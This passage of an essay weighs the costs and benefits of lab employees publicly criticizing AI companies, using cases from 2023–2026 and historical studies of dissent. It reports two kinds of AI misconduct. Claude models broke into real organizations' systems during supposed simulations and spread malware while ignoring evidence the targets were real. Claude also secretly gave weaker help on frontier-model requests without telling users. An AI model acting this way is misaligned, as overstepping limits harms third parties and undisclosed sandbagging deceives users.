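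OpenAI also had legal reasons to back down. Threatening to take back equity that people had already earned may have been illegal, and former staff might have sued. Still, the company had kept the terms for years and dropped them within days of the report, so publicity best explains the timing.

The harm the episode did to OpenAI is harder to measure. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same week, and Leike criticized the company publicly. A researcher who turned down a job at OpenAI that summer could have done so because of the agreements, the resignations or the earlier board crisis.

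The correction also made further criticism easier. The Right to Warn letter came out less than two weeks after the releases, and five former OpenAI employees signed it by name. Some might have signed anyway, but they no longer had to risk their equity. In the model, *c* and *k* describe one objection and one correction, so they leave out this kind of benefit.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

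A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he had private information about similar agreements at Anthropic. He was confident that the company had offered at least one employee a significant amount of money to promise never to criticize it and never to mention the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened to take back equity.

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, then revealed that he had been under such an agreement since leaving Anthropic in 2022. When he called on AI companies to drop these agreements, he was not allowed to say he had signed one. Nanda later posted the text, in which each side promised to make no "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's existence confidential. The agreement made exceptions for reporting crimes and regulatory breaches,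 and for disclosures that British law protects.

He thought Anthropic had treated him well in other ways. It had paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes, and he had no equity that it could threaten to take away. But he had accepted cash for signing, and he later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, told Habryka on LessWrong (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*) that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed them could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He also asked readers to keep up the pressure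 on Anthropic and other developers.

McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade it. McCandlish answered that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements and was only saying that everyone was now free to discuss them. Habryka said this was not the direct admission he wanted.

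Habryka was right about the wording, at least in Nanda's case, since an agreement to keep its own existence secret is hard to misunderstand. McCandlish was not necessarily lying, as Nanda thought he might not have known about it. But Jack Clark had confirmed that the first reply was Anthropic's official position, so the company was responsible for its accuracy.

Habryka's post probably wasn't the only cause of the change. If Anthropic began removing the terms on June 1, it started soon after Piper's report on OpenAI and before Habryka posted. Its staff had apparently seen OpenAI's scandal and checked their own paperwork, but they hadn't told the public or the former employees who were still keeping quiet. Anthropic had also reportedly refused a departing employee's request to remove the clause. Nanda got his release when he asked for it, after the discussion began.

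There is no sign that this hurt Anthropic. Similar clauses are common in severance agreements, and most readers could see that OpenAI's threat to people's equity was worse. Anthropic had gained very little by keeping Nanda's criticism quiet for two years. Once he could speak freely, he said he was broadly a fan of the company, had recommended that friends take safety jobs there, and would consider going back. His main criticism was that it seemed too willing to push the frontier and had not clearly explained its change of policy.

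### Quick fixes in 2026

Two smaller cases from 2026 followed a similar course. The terms of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos, stopped partners from sharing some of the security flaws they found, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company to object. In May, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), an announcement from his office, reported that Anthropic had added exceptions. His letter may not have been the only cause, since politicians tend to claim credit for such changes and some of the partners may also have complained.

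In June, readers of Anthropic's technical report on its new models noticed that Claude would detect requests for help building frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologized for making the wrong tradeoff and said it would tell users when the limit applied. It kept the limit, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

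These critics had advantages that an ordinary employee lacks. Gottheimer could make trouble for Anthropic in Congress, and the users could switch to a competitor. Each also wanted something the company could grant without slowing its research or losing a customer. Their success is better evidence about easy requests than about the objections an employee would be most afraid to publish.

### The letter to Congress about the break-ins

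On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. A contractor had intended the tests to be simulations with no internet access but left them connected by mistake. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

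Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked Anthropic for details on August 10, in a letter that Casar's office published. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. The company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. For example, it hadn't said how often models used inside the company had acted outside the limits set for them, or whether these three incidents were the only ones.

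Anthropic also blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a claim Calvin later put on his list. Several people on LessWrong objected that this played down what the models had done. Somebody had left the connection open, but the models then ignored strong evidence that they were attacking real systems. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, said publicly that the statement was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding.

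Anthropic's detailed assessment supports the critics. In it, the company attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The July report had accepted that the models thought they were in a simulation, largely because they kept writing this in their reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

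Its researchers tested the belief by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

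Outside scrutiny also exposed a fourth break-in, so Casar had been right to ask whether there were only three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently, staff found a set that their first search had missed. It contained the fourth break-in, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

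It is unclear how much of this the critics caused. The experiments were already under way when Anthropic replied to Congress in August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) promised an in-depth analysis two days before Casar complained about the reply. Anthropic says it made its early mistakes because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is believable. It might have revised its account without any pressure, though perhaps in less detail.

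As with the non-disparagement agreements, trouble at OpenAI seems to have made Anthropic check its own conduct. According to Casar, Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and the earliest of the three incidents had by then gone unnoticed for about three months. If OpenAI's disclosure did prompt the review, staff who want a safer lab to improve may sometimes get results by publicizing a failing that its rivals share.

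The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that neither company had been transparent enough, so Anthropic did lose some political goodwill because of what it told Congress and what it left out. If a colleague had persuaded the company to change the letter before sending it, Anthropic would have avoided the embarrassment. Perez's public correction probably limited the damage.

### The leaked draft bill

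In October 2026 someone leaked to the press a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates objected most strongly to the preemption section, which would override some state AI laws. They also thought the draft made it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Because the draft was confidential, nobody outside Anthropic and those offices could have objected earlier, and it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's own staff did.

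Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, responded within days. He said the draft turned ideas that Anthropic had already published into legislative language, and didn't include everything the company wanted. He then made different offers on different points:

- On preemption, he promised to rewrite the wording. It would be clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.
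- On blocking models, he defended the plan to make the Commerce Department go to court first. He agreed that the standard of proof couldn't be so high that the government never used the power, but offered only to keep talking.
- On how much harm a risk would have to threaten before the law applied, he said that the draft copied California's threshold and that it was probably time to look at this again.

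Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied because he thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. He also pointed out that officials might have to rely on an evaluator chosen by the lab for nearly everything they knew. In a later post, he wrote that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

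Critics got their firmest promise where the draft conflicted with Anthropic's published framework. Cimino said the new wording on state law would better match that framework, so he could concede the point without admitting that the company's policy was wrong. Stein-Perlman's request for a bug bounty had the same advantage. An employee deciding which objections to publish could reasonably start with those where the company has broken its own rule.

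A promise to rewrite a bill is weaker evidence of correction than a rewritten bill, and drafts usually change as legislators negotiate over them. But after the leak, Anthropic had to explain in public which parts it would defend. Amodei later admitted that the company could have handled the draft better, which suggests that its leaders thought the criticism was at least partly fair.

### Hiring, revenue and the share price

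None of these cases involved a documented loss of staff or revenue. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so years of criticism haven't stopped it from growing. It could still have lost people it badly wanted to hire, since a headcount doesn't show who declined an offer.

A lab could test whether criticism harms recruitment by comparing the share of candidates who accepted its offers in the months before and after an episode, and checking whether its rivals saw the same change. It could do this separately for safety researchers, the recruits Karnofsky worries about. The labs have these records but don't publish them, so for now the claim that criticism harms recruitment is a plausible guess.

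Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 might seem a better test, because the share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Public criticism was unusually intense at the time, since Coxon had recently resigned and critics had just published the MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter against the company. By Nolan's figures, the company lost roughly 40% of its value in the nine days after its first day of trading.

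We can't attribute the fall to the critics, because AI stocks in general were dropping at the time. Most of the criticism was also public before trading began, so investors could account for it in the first price. And many critics accused Anthropic of moving too fast towards more powerful AI, which some investors may have found encouraging.

The first-day price is no better as evidence that criticism is harmless. Investors valued the company at well over a trillion dollars despite the criticism, but they might have valued it higher without it. A large company can also lose something that matters for safety while its value hardly changes. For example, some prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, which may make it harder for the company to hire their colleagues and students.

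That loss of goodwill is the most credible harm in any of the Anthropic cases. But these researchers turned against the company because of what they believe it has done, and its internal critics can be blamed only for telling them about it. If what the critics said is accurate, their silence would have left Anthropic with a better reputation than it deserved.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who spoke publicly | What people had tried inside | What the lab changed | Harm to the lab | Other explanations |
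|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner's paper, 2023 | An OpenAI director | Directors had questioned Altman for years | Nothing the paper criticized | Board crisis, followed by a quick recovery | Long-standing distrust and a dispute over board seats |
| OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, 2024 | A journalist | Little, as most staff didn't know | Released former staff | Unclear, as senior staff resigned the same week | Legal risk |
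| Anthropic's non-disparagement terms, 2024 | Habryka, then Nanda | One reported request, which the company refused | Dropped the terms and let people discuss them | None documented | The scandal at OpenAI |
| Glasswing secrecy terms, 2026 | A congressman | Not public | Added exceptions | None documented | Possible complaints from partners |
| Hidden limit on Claude, 2026 | Users | Not public | Made the limit visible but kept it | None documented | Fear of losing customers |
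| Letter to Congress, 2026 | Members of Congress, outside critics and Perez | Not public | Acknowledged misalignment | Some lawmakers' trust | An investigation already under way |
| Draft federal bill, 2026 | An unknown leaker and policy critics | Not public | Promised new wording on state law | None documented | Ordinary negotiation |

The labs changed something in six of these seven cases, but this sample can't show how often public criticism works. People remember complaints that led to an apology or a new policy, and journalists write about them, while a complaint the company ignored usually leaves only an old forum post. An estimate of *c*, the chance of a correction, would have to include those failures too. For example, critics of the 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy did not get Anthropic to restore its promise to pause.

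Objections that succeeded in private are also missing from the table, because the company fixed the problem before outsiders heard about it. If there are many of these, the table makes public criticism look more necessary than it is.

The table better shows what kind of correction critics can expect. Labs dropped embarrassing contract terms, revealed a hidden restriction and revised statements they could no longer defend. None of them gave up a model, a large contract or its competitive position. An employee who wants a change that large can't cite any of these cases as proof that going public would achieve it.

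## Whether rivals and opponents of regulation use the criticism

An engineer who criticizes her lab in public can't stop a rival's recruiter or an anti-regulation lobbyist from quoting her. That is a good reason to stay quiet only if such people use insiders' criticism and would have much less material without hers. Anthropic's disputes between October 2025 and November 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

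### The regulatory capture charge

Many safety advocates worry about supporting the charge that talk of AI danger is a bid for regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit. For instance, a large lab might exaggerate the danger to get expensive testing requirements that its smaller competitors can't afford.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in a post on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging startups.

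Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, didn't need a disgruntled insider to accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He was responding to Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

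Sacks also used an ally's praise of Anthropic against the company. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder, defended Anthropic. In a reply quoted by 404 Media, Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against President Trump and sarcastically thanked him for clarifying that Anthropic was one of the good guys. He added that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California.

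The complaint about startups doesn't fit California's SB 53 well. Anthropic backed that law, but according to 404 Media, it requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, so it applies to Anthropic but to almost no startups. Sacks had a better case about state regulation in general. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and a small company would find it harder than Anthropic to comply with many different state laws.

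Other hostile commentators also attacked Anthropic without relying on criticism from insiders. In April 2026, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) said ordinary investors could be hurt after Amodei and his "rich liberal pals cash in", and called Claude "woke". When the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models that June, The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* said the company had caused the crisis itself, since no company had done more to warn people about the technology. Staff can't prevent this kind of attack by keeping quiet, because it draws on what their leaders say.

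### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that three accusations cynics make against AI companies are clearly false. Cynics accuse the companies of hyping their products, of distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism, or, most often, of seeking regulatory capture.

He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried as those who have one. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. He also cites the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, though Bengio is the better example because Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

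Amodei was also worried about AI before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, he, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others debated how to deal with the danger, and a 62-page record of the debate survives. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might avert such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

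Alexander adds that if these were corporate plots, they would be "incredibly dumb" ones.

This is strong evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. But his sincerity in 2013 is little help in judging whether Anthropic's proposals favor Anthropic. That depends on the details of each proposal, because people who sincerely fear a technology can still write rules that suit their own company. Safety advocates had that kind of worry about the company's draft federal bill.

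### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation is the best test so far of what happens when an insider's criticism reaches a huge audience. On September 8, 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which the researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were. He asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down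 because it was happening anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company's shares. He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Mills also quotes his explanation that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. The number of readers was probably smaller than the number of views, since one person can account for several.

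Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, confirmed that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

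In the posts that Nolan quotes, neither man repeated Coxon's judgment that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. They confirmed his description of the danger and the race, which Anthropic's leaders also largely accept. In *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a company spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had always been open about the risks and had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei went further, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo contrasts this remark with Amodei's plan to keep building.

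Senator Bernie Sanders, the politician who most visibly used Coxon's words, wanted more regulation. On September 9, he wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. He said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

An Anthropic employee who thinks a pause would be a mistake might still count this as misuse. But it is hard to see it as misuse of Coxon's criticism, since Coxon had asked for different conditions and in November spoke at a rally for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

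### Who Coxon was criticizing

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), recounts a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately.

Coxon is the better authority on what he meant, and his posts support his account. He named both companies in the same sentence and had just resigned from one of them. Amodei could fairly have said that OpenAI's staff looked worse on one point, because Coxon thought they didn't grasp the stakes. But people who race towards a danger they understand arguably deserve more blame than those who haven't understood it.

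Coxon's posts named both Anthropic and OpenAI in their criticism, which probably made them less useful to OpenAI. A recruiter there could hardly send them to a candidate choosing between the two companies. Nobody seems to have documented a major rival using his resignation against Anthropic, although recruiters' private messages would probably not become public.

### The backlash on X

Opponents of regulation responded to Coxon mostly by attacking the people who agreed with him. Two days after he announced his departure, the conservative site Townhall raised questions about it in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), and a broader campaign followed.

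Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticized the evaluation group METR, or claimed that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated long before Coxon resigned, and each spiked just after.

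Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

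This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part, but it doesn't show that they directed the campaign. Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show how much of the wider skepticism came from industry. People with similar interests may respond to the same news in similar ways without coordinating. Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who dismiss the fears as hype. He is a campaigner himself, who runs a watchdog group, the Midas Project, and later signed a statement against Anthropic.

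Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* was another possible trigger besides Coxon. It came out at about the same time, and Johnston thinks it probably explains the attacks on METR.

The engineer who wrote about rushed biological tests feared that a lobbyist would quote her to show that testing laws were pointless. Johnston describes no attack that used a critic's words this way. The accounts attacked the motives and politics of people who warn about AI, and could have done the same to someone who had never criticized a lab. Coxon's resignation seems to have prompted the attacks more than it supplied their content.

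The same weeks also brought support for regulation. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. Many legislators called for regulation, and Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed finding ways to pace frontier development.

These effects could matter more than a lab's lost recruits, because a law applies to everyone. In the earlier numerical example, the benefit of a 5% chance of such a law was twice the harm from speaking. That benefit would be cancelled if opponents used the criticism to make the same law five percentage points less likely. So someone deciding whether to speak has to consider whether the criticism would make a good law more or less likely overall, which can't be judged from the existence of a backlash alone. Coxon's case probably favored regulation at first, but it is too early to know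 whether that will last.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Two months later, safety advocates and some of their usual opponents signed the same criticism of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the following evening, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 by November 24.

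*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, first points out that Anthropic is trying to build self-improving AI before anyone else, even though the company warns that such systems might escape human control or put too much power in a few hands. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

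The organizers explain in a preamble that they chose this company because they think only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. They accept that its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and signed the statement, had already given a similar answer to people who asked why she attacked Anthropic when other companies were worse. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argued that Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by popularizing the idea that this can be done safely. On this view, the trust Anthropic has earned is part of the danger, so protecting its reputation would be a mistake even if it were somewhat more careful than they are.

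The signatories come from camps that rarely cooperate:

- Safety researchers and campaigners, such as Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Mikhail Samin.
- Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who founded the e/acc movement, whose members want to accelerate AI development.
- Founders of other AI companies, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, George Hotz of the tiny corp, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.
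- Critics who focus on AI's present harms, such as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence.
- Well-known academics with no obvious stake in the industry, including the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognize the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is good for everyone (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). He also said some groups agreed with the statement but would not sign it.

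### Whether the coalition confirms the fear

The coalition partly confirms the fear, because safety advocates put their names to a sentence that opponents of regulation can quote with approval. The phrase "self-serving regulation" can mean opposite things. Constantin reports that the center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, while Sacks had complained that it lobbied for regulation at all. Verdon and Soares could both accept the phrase while wanting very different laws, and the statement contains no policy proposal that would force them to choose.

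Some of the founders who signed may also benefit if people trust Anthropic less. For example, a researcher put off Anthropic by the statement might consider working at River AI. But the statement's website names no current leader of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, which are better placed to gain from Anthropic's losses.

In other ways, the case doesn't fit the fear that opponents will exploit criticism. The center organized the coalition itself and welcomed people it normally disagrees with, so nobody took its words out of context. It based its main charges on things outsiders could already see, such as Anthropic's pitch to investors and the February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the organizers could have written nearly the same text even if every Anthropic employee had kept quiet that year.

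The signatories seem to share one real concern, that a company shouldn't be able to gain enormous power by promising to use it responsibly. Someone can hold that view whether they fear extinction or overregulation. Legislators would find this agreement more useful if the signatories had also agreed on what to do.

The statement "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" would have been harder to exploit if it had been more precise. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a company can be the best of the available options and still not be good enough. A rival can't easily use that sentence to recruit from Anthropic, because it implies the rival is worse. The statement about Anthropic loses that comparison when someone quotes it without the preamble.

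### The Pentagon dispute as a test

If allies hold back criticism to avoid helping a lab's opponents, we would expect them to do so most when those opponents are powerful and active. Anthropic faced such opponents in early 2026. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, and in February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop the implied promise to pause. An ally who supported the company against the Pentagon had an unusually good reason not to criticize the policy change.

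There is no public evidence that allies muted their criticism, and some evidence that they didn't. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an AI safety newsletter that covered the dispute, criticized the policy change and warned of a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. Mowshowitz and several people on LessWrong also objected to the new policy.

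Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also criticized the change and accused Anthropic of dropping its "veneer of safety". But she thought the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, so she was never one of the allies whose reluctance to criticize is in question.

A few examples of criticism can't rule out that other people held back, because unpublished objections leave no record. A better test would choose a group of allies in advance and count their public criticisms of Anthropic in the months before, during and after the dispute. Nobody seems to have done this. Even then, criticism might drop only because the allies admired Anthropic's conduct in the dispute, which Amodei counts among the company's costly stands for safety.

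### How silence can help the same opponents

Opponents can also use a researcher's silence about a lab. Some of the accounts Johnston tracked accused people who warn about AI of trying to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. That accusation is easier to believe about someone who constantly warns of catastrophe but never criticizes either company. Brangus noticed that readers take a researcher's silence about a lab as approval. A hostile reader can take it as evidence that the researcher works for the lab's benefit.

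Public critics make the accusation of a corporate plot harder to sustain. Alexander cites Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Both men sent what Helen Toner's paper calls a costly signal. People who suspect a plot have to explain why former employees with such fears didn't all leave quietly. Similarly, nobody could plausibly call the Center for AI Safety an agent of Anthropic after November 18.

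The backlash grew in the weeks after a former employee attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic at his own expense, and its promoters kept accusing safety advocates of serving those companies. People with a financial interest in preventing regulation will probably keep making this accusation whatever the advocates say. Legislators and journalists who haven't made up their minds are a more promising audience. It is plausible, though untested, that they trust groups more when those groups criticize the labs.

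This argument is stronger against a general habit of silence than against one person's silence. As long as Coxon, Calvin and others keep criticizing Anthropic in public, one quiet engineer won't make the whole safety movement look like the company's agent. But she may look like one herself if she later testifies for a law that Anthropic supports and can't point to a time when she publicly disagreed with the company.

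## Whether staff who stay quiet keep influence and use it

An employee may keep an objection private to protect her influence inside the lab. This trade is worthwhile only if she still has that influence when an important decision comes up and then uses it.

### The effectiveness trap

The classic description of how this goes wrong is James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), an essay for The Atlantic. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States got deeper into the Vietnam War. He wanted to explain how able officials with high ideals had produced such a bad policy, and where the doubters among them had been.

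Many Washington officials who stayed quiet were protecting what people there called their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing colleagues could whisper about an official was that he was losing his effectiveness, so officials chose their fights carefully. They gave way on one issue so that they could be effective on later ones, and they stayed in their jobs because they might still prevent a few bad things from inside. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. He had seen it catch even senior officials who were rich and famous and had little left to gain.

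Officials who did speak up had a different problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began expressing doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he had rather enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

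The doubters also ended up defending the war, because their superiors thought they would be good at calming its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on public relations about Vietnam. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

An AI lab could treat its most worried employees in much the same way, by inviting their objections at every meeting and then sending them to reassure outsiders. Karnofsky's long public defense of Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy isn't an example, since he led the change and believed in it. But if a lab always listens to its best-known skeptic and then always decides against them, the skeptic probably has less influence than the invitations suggest.

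Another difference is that Thomson's officials held back inside the government as well as outside it, whereas the employee in the argument for restraint is supposed to be silent only in public. If she argues hard with her managers, she hasn't fallen into the trap just because she doesn't post on X. But her reasoning may also apply inside the company. If she would lose the leaders' trust by criticizing the lab publicly, she might also lose some of it by raising an unwelcome objection in a meeting.

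Staying inside did some good even over Vietnam. Thomson accepted that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. In March 1968, about when the essay appeared, the new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, turned against further escalation and helped persuade Johnson to limit the bombing. Clifford's reputation as a supporter of the war probably made him more persuasive. He also had an advantage that Ball had lacked, because a major enemy offensive that winter had shaken public confidence in the war.

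### Why the moment to speak may never come

Hirschman, the economist who described exit and voice, noticed that the case for staying in an organization can seem stronger as the organization becomes more harmful. If a government might start a disastrous war, it seems important to have somebody sensible in the room when it decides. He even suggested that some "spinelessness" among the more enlightened officials of a powerful state could therefore be useful. But he also saw that people who stay for selfish reasons could easily use the same argument.

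Evidence that an AI lab has become more dangerous would normally be a reason for its employees to leave or speak publicly. An employee who accepts Hirschman's argument can treat the same evidence as a reason to stay and keep her influence, so she can oppose an even worse decision later.

Even an employee who sincerely intends to speak up when it matters may never do it. Suppose she can make one serious public objection, which would end her influence. The lab's decisions become 20% more important each year as its models improve, and each year she has a 10% chance of losing her influence anyway, perhaps in a reorganization. Her objection is then worth about 8% more in expectation if she waits a year, and because this is true every year, she always has a reason to wait. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

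If speaking this year is worth 1, planning to speak next year is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so she waits. Planning to speak in ten years is worth 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.16, even though she has only a 35% chance of still having any influence by then. But when the tenth year arrives, the same comparison favors waiting for the eleventh. If she repeats the comparison every year, she never speaks, so she never uses the influence she saved.

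She hasn't miscalculated in any single year, so checking her sums again won't help. In this example, waiting stops being attractive if her chance of losing her influence rises above one in six each year, or if she knows that a particular decision is her last chance. People who fear an AI catastrophe generally believe there will be a last chance, but they may not recognize it until afterwards.

Promotion can make this worse, because a more senior employee has more influence to lose. The obvious remedy is for employees to decide beforehand what would prompt them to act, as Hatfield-Dodds did by writing down what would make him quit. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to publish before joining Anthropic. Both arrangements make it harder to keep postponing the decision about whether to speak, though neither guarantees that a person will.

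### Two studies of people who spoke up

Officials who resign rarely protest publicly, at least in American government. For their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined 389 resignations from top federal posts between 1900 and 1970 and found that only 34 of these officials (8.7%) protested publicly as they left. The protesters seldom returned to high office, whereas British ministers who resigned in protest often did. Thomson had already suggested one reason American officials stay quiet, which is that they have no seat in a parliament to go back to.

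Many of the 355 presumably had nothing to protest about, so 8.7% isn't the rate at which officials with serious objections spoke up. The figures also don't measure how much the officials who left quietly had achieved before they went. But the study does support one premise of the argument for restraint, that public critics lose their influence inside.

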